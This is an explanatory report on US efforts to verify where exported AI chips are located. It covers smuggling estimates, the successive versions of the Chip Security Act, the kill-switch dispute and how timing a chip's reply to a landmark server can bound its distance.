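# Location checks on exported AI chips, and whether they could verify an international AI agreement

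## Why does the United States want to know where exported AI chips are?

Location verification is any method of confirming where a piece of equipment is, from an inspector's visit to a signal the equipment sends back when a distant computer contacts it. Since May 2025, the US Congress has been considering bills that would require some form of it for exported AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. The sponsors of the main bill, the Chip Security Act, want to catch smuggling to China, where US rules forbid the sale of the most advanced chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that methods for enforcing export rules could later help states monitor an international agreement on AI.

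### The chips and the controls

The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, first designed them to handle 3D scenes in video games, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). Drawing a scene and training an AI model both take a vast number of small calculations that can run at the same time. Nvidia's recent GPU generations are Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and Rubin.

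Training needs these chips in bulk, and a short formula shows why. Avellar and Grunewald give the total computation a customer has used as

computation = peak operations per second × utilization × running time in seconds × number of chips

where utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. A developer who already has the fastest chips on sale can raise the total mainly by running them longer or by buying more, and nobody wants to wait. A training run that keeps 100,000 chips busy for three months would keep a single chip busy for 25,000 years. The first Colossus data center of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 220,000 to 230,000 Hopper GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. By that standard a few dozen smuggled chips would do little for a leading Chinese developer. Tens of thousands would do a good deal.

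The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. The department brought advanced AI chips as a class under these controls in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). When a sale needs a license, the exporter must tell BIS what it is shipping, how much, where, and through which parties, and must name the company that will finally hold and run the chips (the end user). The license covers only that transaction. The rules also apply to anyone who later sends the chips to another country (a re-export) or passes them to a new owner in the same country (an in-country transfer).

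Whether a sale needs a license depends on where the chips are going and who is buying them. Until November 2026, the requirement applied to shipments to about 40 countries. It also applied anywhere in the world if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not among the 40, so a locally owned company there could generally buy the chips without a license. On 16 November, BIS released a rule that extends the requirement to those three countries and to Indonesia and Brazil, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. Buyers with a US parent are exempt from the new requirement if BIS receives the monthly reports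 on their purchases, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The US rules on chip exports to China have changed more than once. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a license even for the H20, a chip Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits, and it lifted that restriction in July. In 2026 the US government eased the rules on the H200 in return for 25 percent of the sales. However, its conditions have made shipments hard to approve, and Beijing is reportedly reluctant to buy. Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

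### From the factory to the data center

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes most of them. A chip may go through several rounds of testing, sometimes in another country, before it reaches a customer. Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways that data center operators buy the chips. Some buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from companies that build the chips into servers, such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Others buy through a distribution chain in which a few large distributors supply small resellers scattered around the world. Data center owners may use the machines themselves or rent them out, and some cloud companies, known as neoclouds, specialize in renting out AI chips.

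Each resale puts another company between Nvidia and the machine. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. He added that computers often sit in their boxes at a data center for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. During that time, it is hard to tell a missing machine from one waiting to be installed.

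Legal responsibility also weakens as the chips are resold. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. Under BIS guidance, a red flag, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs, creates a duty to inquire, and an exporter may not "self-blind" by avoiding information. Foreign resellers are liable under US law too. BIS can impose civil penalties on them by itself, but a criminal case requires an indictment and an extradition. Tracing the chips requires company records and perhaps inspections abroad, and Avellar and Grunewald think that may be impractical without formal cooperation from the other government.

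BIS's own files do not show which chips are in a given building today. License applications and export filings show what has shipped over time, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. One program, for foreign data centers that BIS had approved in advance, did require such logs and twice-yearly reports. The November 2026 rule removed that program when it rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. The agency also has a small budget and outdated technology. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

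Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually start by importing chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia. A shell company or distributor there relabels the chips and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. A shipment can contain anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

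### Nvidia's two accounts

For a long time Nvidia denied that this was happening. In Taipei, Huang told Bloomberg News that his customers knew the rules and monitored themselves, and that the hardware was too big to smuggle easily (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China*, 17 May 2025). Fortune quoted him as saying, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system, with up to 72 GPUs, weighs nearly two tons. That weight would deter someone smuggling in a suitcase, but it is no great obstacle to the method Grunewald describes, in which the machines travel as ordinary freight under a false label.

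Huang gave a different account to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The committee was examining reports of chip diversion and his ties to an executive at a customer under investigation for it. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said. It was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). But he said Nvidia had complied with the export rules and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

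The amount of smuggling remains in dispute. In October 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket" and that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

### How many chips have reached China?

Every published figure for smuggled AI chips is inferred from partial evidence. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, could offer only a best guess, which was low (CNAS 2023). Its later paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), used a probabilistic model. The newsletter ChinaTalk and the research organization Epoch AI have since extended the estimates to the end of 2025.

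Newer chips are much faster than older ones, so the later estimates are given in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100. The ranges below for 2024 and after are Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Plausibly low thousands | Authors' best guess |
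| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | Open sources and a probabilistic model |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS's 2024 figure, projected forward |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Blend of two models, one of diversion and one of resale |

Epoch AI's diversion model starts from a database of indictments and press investigations whose allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, an indictment of people at Super Micro and a gap between the number of chips that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported and the number that Nvidia could count at its sites. Courts have yet to test most of the allegations. Epoch AI discounts the total for claims that may be false or overstated, then scales it up for undetected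 smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of diversion has been detected. It bases that proportion partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent. The estimate depends heavily on this guess, since a detection rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent. The model's median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

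The resale model is based on sales inside China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI multiplies a plausible number of dealers by a plausible number of chips sold per dealer each year, which it sets between 204 and 12,000 for most of the period. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is about 700,000, with a wider range.

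The two models roughly agree, which is some evidence that their estimates are right. Agreement between the organizations is weaker evidence, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS.

In November 2026, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much larger estimate, claiming that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China. Tom's Hardware divided that by each chip's rated power and got 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, either of which would exceed the top of Epoch AI's range. But SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count or explain how it converted chips to gigawatts, so it is hard to give the estimate much weight yet. If its figure includes cooling and other equipment, the number of chips is lower.

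Trade and procurement records, by contrast, show very little. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the American non-profit C4ADS searched these records and traced 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. These totals are minimums, because C4ADS counted only chips that the records name explicitly.

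Nvidia's figure of half of one percent refers to smuggling that has come before the courts, so it isn't directly comparable to these estimates. Epoch AI's median estimate, which includes undetected smuggling, is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. That is small relative to Nvidia's business, but it is roughly a third of all the computing power in China. Even the low end of the range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is more than xAI's first Colossus held.

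### Location, user and use

These smuggling estimates don't include chips that Chinese companies use remotely without importing them. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told the AFP news agency in early November 2026. He said a data center in Johor, Malaysia, could hold Nvidia GPUs in full compliance with the rules while a customer in Shenzhen logged in. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, has said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes remote access in its estimate of China's total computing power, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and lists remote access and smuggling as the two largest sources of uncertainty.

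Where a chip is, who uses it and what it computes are therefore separate questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others. Avellar and Grunewald sort their proposed checks into end-location, end-user and end-use verification. In Wu's example, the chip is where it should be, but its user is in China. In October 2026, Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 banned B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. It found them through monitoring software that was reachable from outside, but could not tell where they physically were.

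The November 2026 rule extends US controls from where chips are to who can use them. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give companies from China or the other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The requirement can also arise after delivery, if a data center takes on such a customer. A location check would not detect that change, because the chips would not have moved.

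The third question matters because the rule exempts computing power that a customer uses exclusively for a commercial recommender system, which is software that picks products or posts to show people. Whether a data center needs a license can therefore depend on what its chips are running. The amount of computing power doesn't reliably show this. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not take an exceptionally large amount.

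## What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act mainly concerns where chips are located. It would also make exporters report some changes in who is using their chips, and its first version would have required the Commerce Department to study ways of checking what the chips compute. Its other requirements depend on the version. The sponsors introduced the bill in May 2025, and a draft replacement followed in July. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a less demanding version that gives companies more choice about how to verify a chip's location. News reports and campaign groups often confuse the versions.

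### The bill of May 2025

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the Senate bill on 8 May 2025. A week later, eight House members from both parties introduced a similar bill, sponsored by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, was a co-lead, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Senate bill gives the Secretary of Defense a role in studying further security measures, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025). The House bill leaves that study to the Commerce Department alone.

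The bill identifies the products it covers by export control classification number, the code that the Commerce Department uses for each type of controlled product, rather than by chip model. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), a copy of the House text in a database of AI legislation, lists two codes for chips (3A090 and 3A001.z), two for computers and other products (4A090 and 4A003.z), and any code that later replaces them. The bill would apply to servers as well as individual chips, and its coverage would change whenever BIS redefined the codes.

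Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to require that these products be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". Each product would need a mechanism before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. A chip already in Malaysia when the rule took effect would therefore not need one until someone resold it or shipped it on.

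The bill defines a chip security mechanism broadly, as any security mechanism that works through software, firmware (the basic software stored in a device), hardware or physical means. It doesn't specify how to locate a chip. But the techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. This requirement and the six-month deadline would in practice limit Commerce to techniques that work with existing chips. Cotton's office said the bill allows more time for other mechanisms because chipmakers plan each new generation years ahead.

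Companies and sponsors disagree about whether location verification is feasible even now. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. Foster's account is one sponsor's recollection, but it fits a statement attributed to Nvidia in *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund page campaigning for the bill. According to that page, Nvidia said software-based location verification is "technically feasible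 to develop".

### What exporters would have to report

The bill's second main duty, also due within 180 days, falls on anyone who has "a license or other authorization" to export the chips. They would have to report promptly to the head of BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip

- is somewhere other than the location in the license application;
- has gone to a user other than the one in the application; or
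- has undergone tampering or attempted tampering, including attempts to disable its location check or to fake its location.

Today an exporter who sees a red flag must inquire into it. The bill would add a duty to tell the government, but it does not define the "credible information" that would trigger this duty. A chip that stops responding to location checks may be on its way to China, or its owner may have switched it off for repairs. Commerce would have to decide whether a missing response must be reported, and the value of the duty would depend a lot on that decision.

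The duty also depends on comparing a chip's location and user with those in a license application, so on a plain reading it would not cover a sale that needed no license. That was a serious gap until the November 2026 BIS rule extended the license requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

The bill also says that Commerce "may" keep a record of the exported chips, including the location and current end user of each, and could require license holders to supply the information. BIS has no such registry at present, and a future administration could decide not to keep one. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that even country-level locations would help BIS separate the chips that are very likely still in the right place from those that need a closer look.

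### The study of further mechanisms

Commerce would have a year to work out whether chips need more than a location check. The introduced bill lists what it must examine:

- ways to prevent people from tampering with chips or disabling them;
- workload verification, meaning checks on what a chip has computed;
- methods to "modify the functionality" of chips that someone has acquired illegally; and
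- any other method that Commerce thinks suitable for preventing unauthorized use.

For each method, Commerce would estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of new security holes, and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat the method at scale. That last estimate would be valuable because a method that costs $50 per chip to defeat would do little to deter smuggling of chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each.

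The study could lead to binding rules. If Commerce found a mechanism appropriate, it would have to make that mechanism mandatory on exported chips within two years of finishing the study, or about three years after the bill became law. Congress would receive a report but would not vote again. Commerce would have to "prioritize confidentiality" in applying these rules. It would also review new mechanisms every year for several years and recommend where the government could relax export controls for chips that have them.

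The sponsors present this last part as a benefit to the industry. The bill's preamble suggests that if the government can detect smuggling, it can allow larger and faster shipments to more countries. However, the bill does not require Commerce to relax any export restrictions.

### Foster's earlier plan

Foster had wanted to go further. On 5 May 2025, ten days before the House bill appeared, he described a plan to give regulators six months to write rules for tracking chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Regulators would also write rules to stop chips from starting up without the proper export license. Reuters described this start-up check as more complex to build than tracking. Foster said it was time to begin detailed discussions with chipmakers about both.

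A location check could reveal that a chip had been smuggled, but the chip would keep running in China while the exporter filed a report and BIS decided what to do. If chips instead needed a valid license to start, a smuggled chip would be useless from the first day, unless someone could defeat the license check. But whoever controlled the licenses would also have some power over other people's data centers.

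The House bill made only location verification mandatory. Its closest provision to Foster's start-up check was an instruction to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips.

### The draft of July 2025

Congressional committees often rewrite a bill by means of a substitute, which replaces the whole text and keeps the bill's number. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, is a draft of such a substitute, with the changes marked on the original. It doubles the main deadline to a year. Chips no longer have to be "outfitted with" a mechanism, only "secured by" one, which makes it easier to count a procedure such as an inspection. The draft then names the methods that Commerce could accept:

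- regular on-site audits or inventories at the end user's approved site;
- regular certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for, if Commerce finds that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- pings, which are messages exchanged between the chip and a trusted server at a known place; and
- any other method that Commerce finds can establish a chip's location "with significant confidence".

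Any one of these methods would be enough. The audits and certifications matter for air-gapped data centers, which couldn't answer a ping because they have no connection to outside networks. But certification is open only to American companies. A US cloud company could certify the chips in its own data center in Johor, while a Malaysian-owned neocloud there would need inspections, pings or some other approved method.

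Several other changes narrow the bill. Commerce could limit it to products marketed for AI data centers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, likewise describes a draft that leaves out consumer hardware. The July text also exempts companies that manufacture chips without designing them, so the duties would fall on Nvidia rather than TSMC.

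The draft also weakens the study of further mechanisms. It appears to strike out workload verification and methods for modifying illegally acquired chips. One clause replaces new requirements with incentives, such as faster licensing for exporters who adopt better mechanisms. A later clause still requires Commerce to mandate the mechanisms it finds appropriate, so the draft was evidently unfinished.

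The draft would also let Commerce waive the Act's requirements, but only if a foreign direct product rule had failed and enough foreign chips were on the market to undermine the Act's goals. Such a rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Commerce would assess each year how well foreign AI chips compete with American ones, and could issue the rule if it saw a need. It would have to give Congress seven days' notice of a waiver, with figures to support the decision.

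### The version that passed 42–0

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 on 26 March 2026 to send the bill to the full House (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Prosecutors had recently charged a co-founder of Super Micro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China, and the case helped push the bill forward.

The most detailed account of the bill the committee passed comes from Bloomberg, as relayed by ZDNet Korea (2026). Commerce would have a year to complete rules requiring companies to report unapproved movements of chips and changes of end user. Companies could count their existing security practices as chip security mechanisms. The bill would not force them to install location-tracking technology or a remote shutdown function. After consulting other agencies, Commerce could waive some requirements if they threatened American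 competitiveness.

| | Introduced, May 2025 | Draft, July 2025 | Committee version, March 2026, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year for the reporting rules |
| Location verification | Chips "outfitted with" a mechanism | Chips "secured by" a mechanism, with no hardware mandate | No compulsory tracking technology |
| Accepted methods | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism; no examples | Audits, certifications, pings or others that Commerce approves | Existing security practices count |
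| Reports to BIS | Wrong location, wrong user, tampering | The same | Unapproved movement or change of end user |
| Further mechanisms | Study, then possible requirements | Study, with incentives and possible requirements | Study of further safeguards |
| Kill switches | No limit | The Act does not direct Commerce to require them | No compulsory remote shutdown |
| Waiver | None | If a foreign direct product rule fails | If the rules threaten competitiveness |

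The committee's text seems to be based on the July draft, since both allow a year and neither requires hardware, but its waiver is much looser. The July draft would require Commerce to try another rule first and see it fail, while the committee's version requires only a threat to competitiveness. Companies have argued from the start that the bill would harm their competitiveness, so an administration that wanted to use the waiver could cite their argument.

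Other descriptions from the same week sound stricter. The day before the vote, *Action Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, which supports the bill, said the bill would make chip manufacturers adopt "technical security measures". After the vote, the House Select Committee on China said Commerce would have to implement location verification mechanisms, according to Asianet Newsable. As late as the week of 30 November 2026, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* said the bill would require chipmakers to track where their processors are.

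These accounts can mostly be reconciled, because a law can require companies to verify where their chips are and still let them do it by sending an inspector. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that the bill requires some mechanism for knowing the location of chips and accepts inspections, sworn statements by companies, or pings. This fits Huizenga's own summary in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), where he said the bill works by "scaling up best security practices and encouraging innovative technologies". The less demanding description is therefore the better guide to what the committee passed.

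Part of the confusion comes from the public record. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, notes that the committee approved a substitute but lists only the text from May 2025. Anyone who looks the bill up there will find the 180-day deadline and the study of workload verification from the May text, not the terms of the substitute.

The choice of method matters a great deal for smuggling. MIT Technology Review describes pings as the hardest of the three methods to evade. A sworn statement is reliable only if the company making it is honest, and the shell companies that smugglers use would presumably lie. The strictness of the committee's version would depend on which existing practices Commerce accepted, and from whom.

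### Does the bill ban kill switches?

Opponents say the bill could lead to kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops a device from working outside a permitted area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

The bill as introduced in May 2025 contains no such prohibition. It asks Commerce to study how to modify illegally acquired chips, and allows Commerce to make the results compulsory. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interprets that clause as covering a kill switch or a deliberate reduction in performance. That was a fair reading, although the bill would have ordered only the study, and Commerce might have rejected the idea.

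The words the Action Fund quotes appear in the July 2025 draft. It says that nothing in the Act "shall be construed as directing the Secretary of Commerce to" require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The same sentence also covers mechanisms that would weaken a chip's cybersecurity, and the next one says that the Act does not mandate hardware-based location verification.

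This is weaker than a ban, because it says only that the Act does not order Commerce to require kill switches. It does not bar Commerce from requiring them later or Nvidia from building one. CSIS describes a draft with a stronger protection than the July draft, prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. For the version that passed the committee, press reports say only that companies would not have to include a remote shutdown. The newer versions therefore would not require kill switches, but the claim that they forbid them is too strong.

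### The White House position

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that the government explore using location verification features on advanced AI chips to make sure the chips are not in countries of concern. Huizenga and John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, both say that their bill carries out the plan. The bill has the same goal, but the plan only recommends exploring the technology, so the administration could reject a law that requires it without contradicting the plan.

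Huizenga also said that the administration had given technical assistance with the bill. That shows it was willing to shape the text, but not that it supported the bill. As of 11 November 2026, the administration had not endorsed the Chip Security Act or the other chip bills before Congress, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Trump had not spoken in favor of them either.

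### The defense bill

The sponsors' best chance of passing the Act in 2026 is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as essential. The full House has not voted on the Chip Security Act as a separate bill, but The Korea Times reported that the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 includes it. The Senate bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. A separate proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward whistleblowers who report export violations.

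A day later, Newsroom America described the Chip Security Act as only under consideration for the Senate bill. The earlier account is probably right, because Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, spoke that week of chip provisions "currently in the Senate version" and said he would work to keep them in the final version.

"The Senate version" seems to mean a text that a committee approved. The House passed its defense bill 219–206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50–46 because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the level of spending. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text. Negotiators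 from the two chambers have to agree on a compromise, which both chambers must then pass and Trump must sign.

The requirements would depend on which version of the bill the negotiators use. Cotton's original would give Commerce six months to require location verification on every covered export, and would also require a study that could lead to much more extensive requirements. The House committee's version would let companies choose among verification methods and give Commerce a way to avoid imposing the requirement. Press reports on the negotiations generally refer to "the Chip Security Act" without specifying which version.

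Support grew in November and early December, after the reports about Jensen Huang's ties to an executive at Megaspeed. Foster said the affair had won over some of his colleagues. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. His support matters because his committee oversees export controls in the Senate.

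Congress had not agreed on a final text by that date. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing, and he expected concessions. The odds for this bill may well be lower, since he is a campaigner and his figure is an upper estimate for the whole group.

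The negotiators have until 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets and any bill that has not become law lapses. After that, the sponsors would have to reintroduce the Chip Security Act in a House that Democrats control, with Jeffries likely to be speaker.

Foster already has a stricter bill in mind for that Congress. It would require a license to operate an advanced AI chip, and each chip would have to check its license before connecting, Infobae reported. This revives the part of his 2025 plan that the House bill left out. Such a chip would need a way to disable itself, and the July 2025 draft included an assurance to companies that the Act would not require this sort of function.

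## How can anyone tell where a chip is?

The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act includes audits, certifications and pings, and researchers have also suggested live video and sudden demands to hand over particular chips. Timing a chip's reply to a ping has attracted the most attention because it needs no visit and a computer can repeat the check every day on every chip that is online.

### Timing a reply

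No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby. Delay-based location verification turns that fact into a measurement. The fullest account of it is IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In its simplest form the check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number (the challenge) and starts a clock.
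2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and confirms that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step uses this formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter has a license to ship a chip to Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore receives the chip's signed reply 10 milliseconds after querying it. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so the signal traveled at most 2,000 km, or 1,000 km each way. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen. It could be in Johor, but it could also be in Jakarta, which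 is within 1,000 km of Singapore too.

Congestion, detours and the time the chip spends signing all delay the reply, which can only make the chip look farther away than it is. A server would therefore send a series of challenges, typically about 20, and use only the fastest reply. The server also does the timing, so the chip needs no clock that its owner could tamper with.

This makes the evidence one-sided, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out. A fast reply shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. If the reply to Singapore takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes Shenzhen, but it may still be in Johor behind a congested network. A timing check can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside.

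IAPS worked through an example using measured delays between real data centers. A chip in Tokyo answers a server in Osaka with a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka and outside China. A second chip, which its Japanese buyer has resold to a company in Shanghai, takes 24.24 milliseconds each way. That delay shows only that the chip is within 4,848 km of Osaka, a range that includes Shanghai, about 1,400 km away. Because the check can't rule out China, regulators would have a reason to investigate.

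### Which speed should the server assume?

The Shanghai reply is so slow because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an IAPS example, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km to reach a place 7,500 km away. A longer delay doesn't always mean a greater distance. In the data IAPS used, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul.

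Whoever runs the check has to assume a maximum signal speed. The safest choice is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because no equipment can send a signal faster. This gives a looser limit than the speed of light in fiber, so the 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore rather than 1,000 km. But laser and microwave signals can travel faster than signals in fiber. If someone in Shenzhen had a laser or microwave link for most of the route, a chip there could in principle answer Singapore in 20 milliseconds. The fiber limit would then be 2,000 km, which would wrongly clear the chip, while the vacuum limit of 3,000 km would still allow for the chip being in Shenzhen. IAPS doubts that such a link would be practical, since switching from fiber to radio and back adds delay.

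However, the vacuum limit clears fewer of the chips that are where they should be. In the Tokyo case, it extends about 1,400 km from the Osaka server, just reaching Shanghai, so the server could no longer clear a chip that had never left Japan. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS thought this might happen more than half the time.

Calibration gives a tighter limit. The landmarks time messages to one another, and since their positions are known, the results show how far a message usually travels in a given time. An older system described in *GeoFINDR* (2025) fits a straight line to such measurements. An unsigned technical memo, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and based partly on interviews with seven professors, recommends a curve with about 95 percent of the observed distances below it. About one in 20 honest measurements would then fall outside the limit, which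 is one reason the memo recommends collecting several suspicious readings over hours or days before flagging a chip.

A calibrated limit is based on ordinary networks, but a smuggler may use a faster one. If calibration around Singapore showed that a 30-millisecond round trip nearly always meant a distance under 1,500 km, a server relying on that result would clear any chip that answered within 30 milliseconds. A company in Shenzhen could lease dark fiber, which is spare cable that carries nobody else's traffic. If the cable ran fairly straight, the company's chip could reply in not much more than the 26-millisecond minimum, and the server would clear a chip in China. A server using the fiber limit would avoid this mistake, because that limit is based on the speed of light in fiber, which signals in dark fiber cannot exceed.

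Whether the calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum or in fiber matters much less when the server is close to the chips. If a reply takes 1 millisecond, the chip can be at most 150 km away using the vacuum speed, or 100 km using the fiber speed, and either limit is precise enough for most sites.

### Combining several landmarks

The reply time to each landmark sets the radius of a circle around it, and the chip must be inside all of the circles. In the Johor example, the Singapore server's circle had a radius of 1,000 km and included Jakarta. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur received a reply in 4 milliseconds, its circle would have a radius of 400 km and would exclude Jakarta. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes software that uses the distance estimates from all the landmarks to search for the chip's most likely location.

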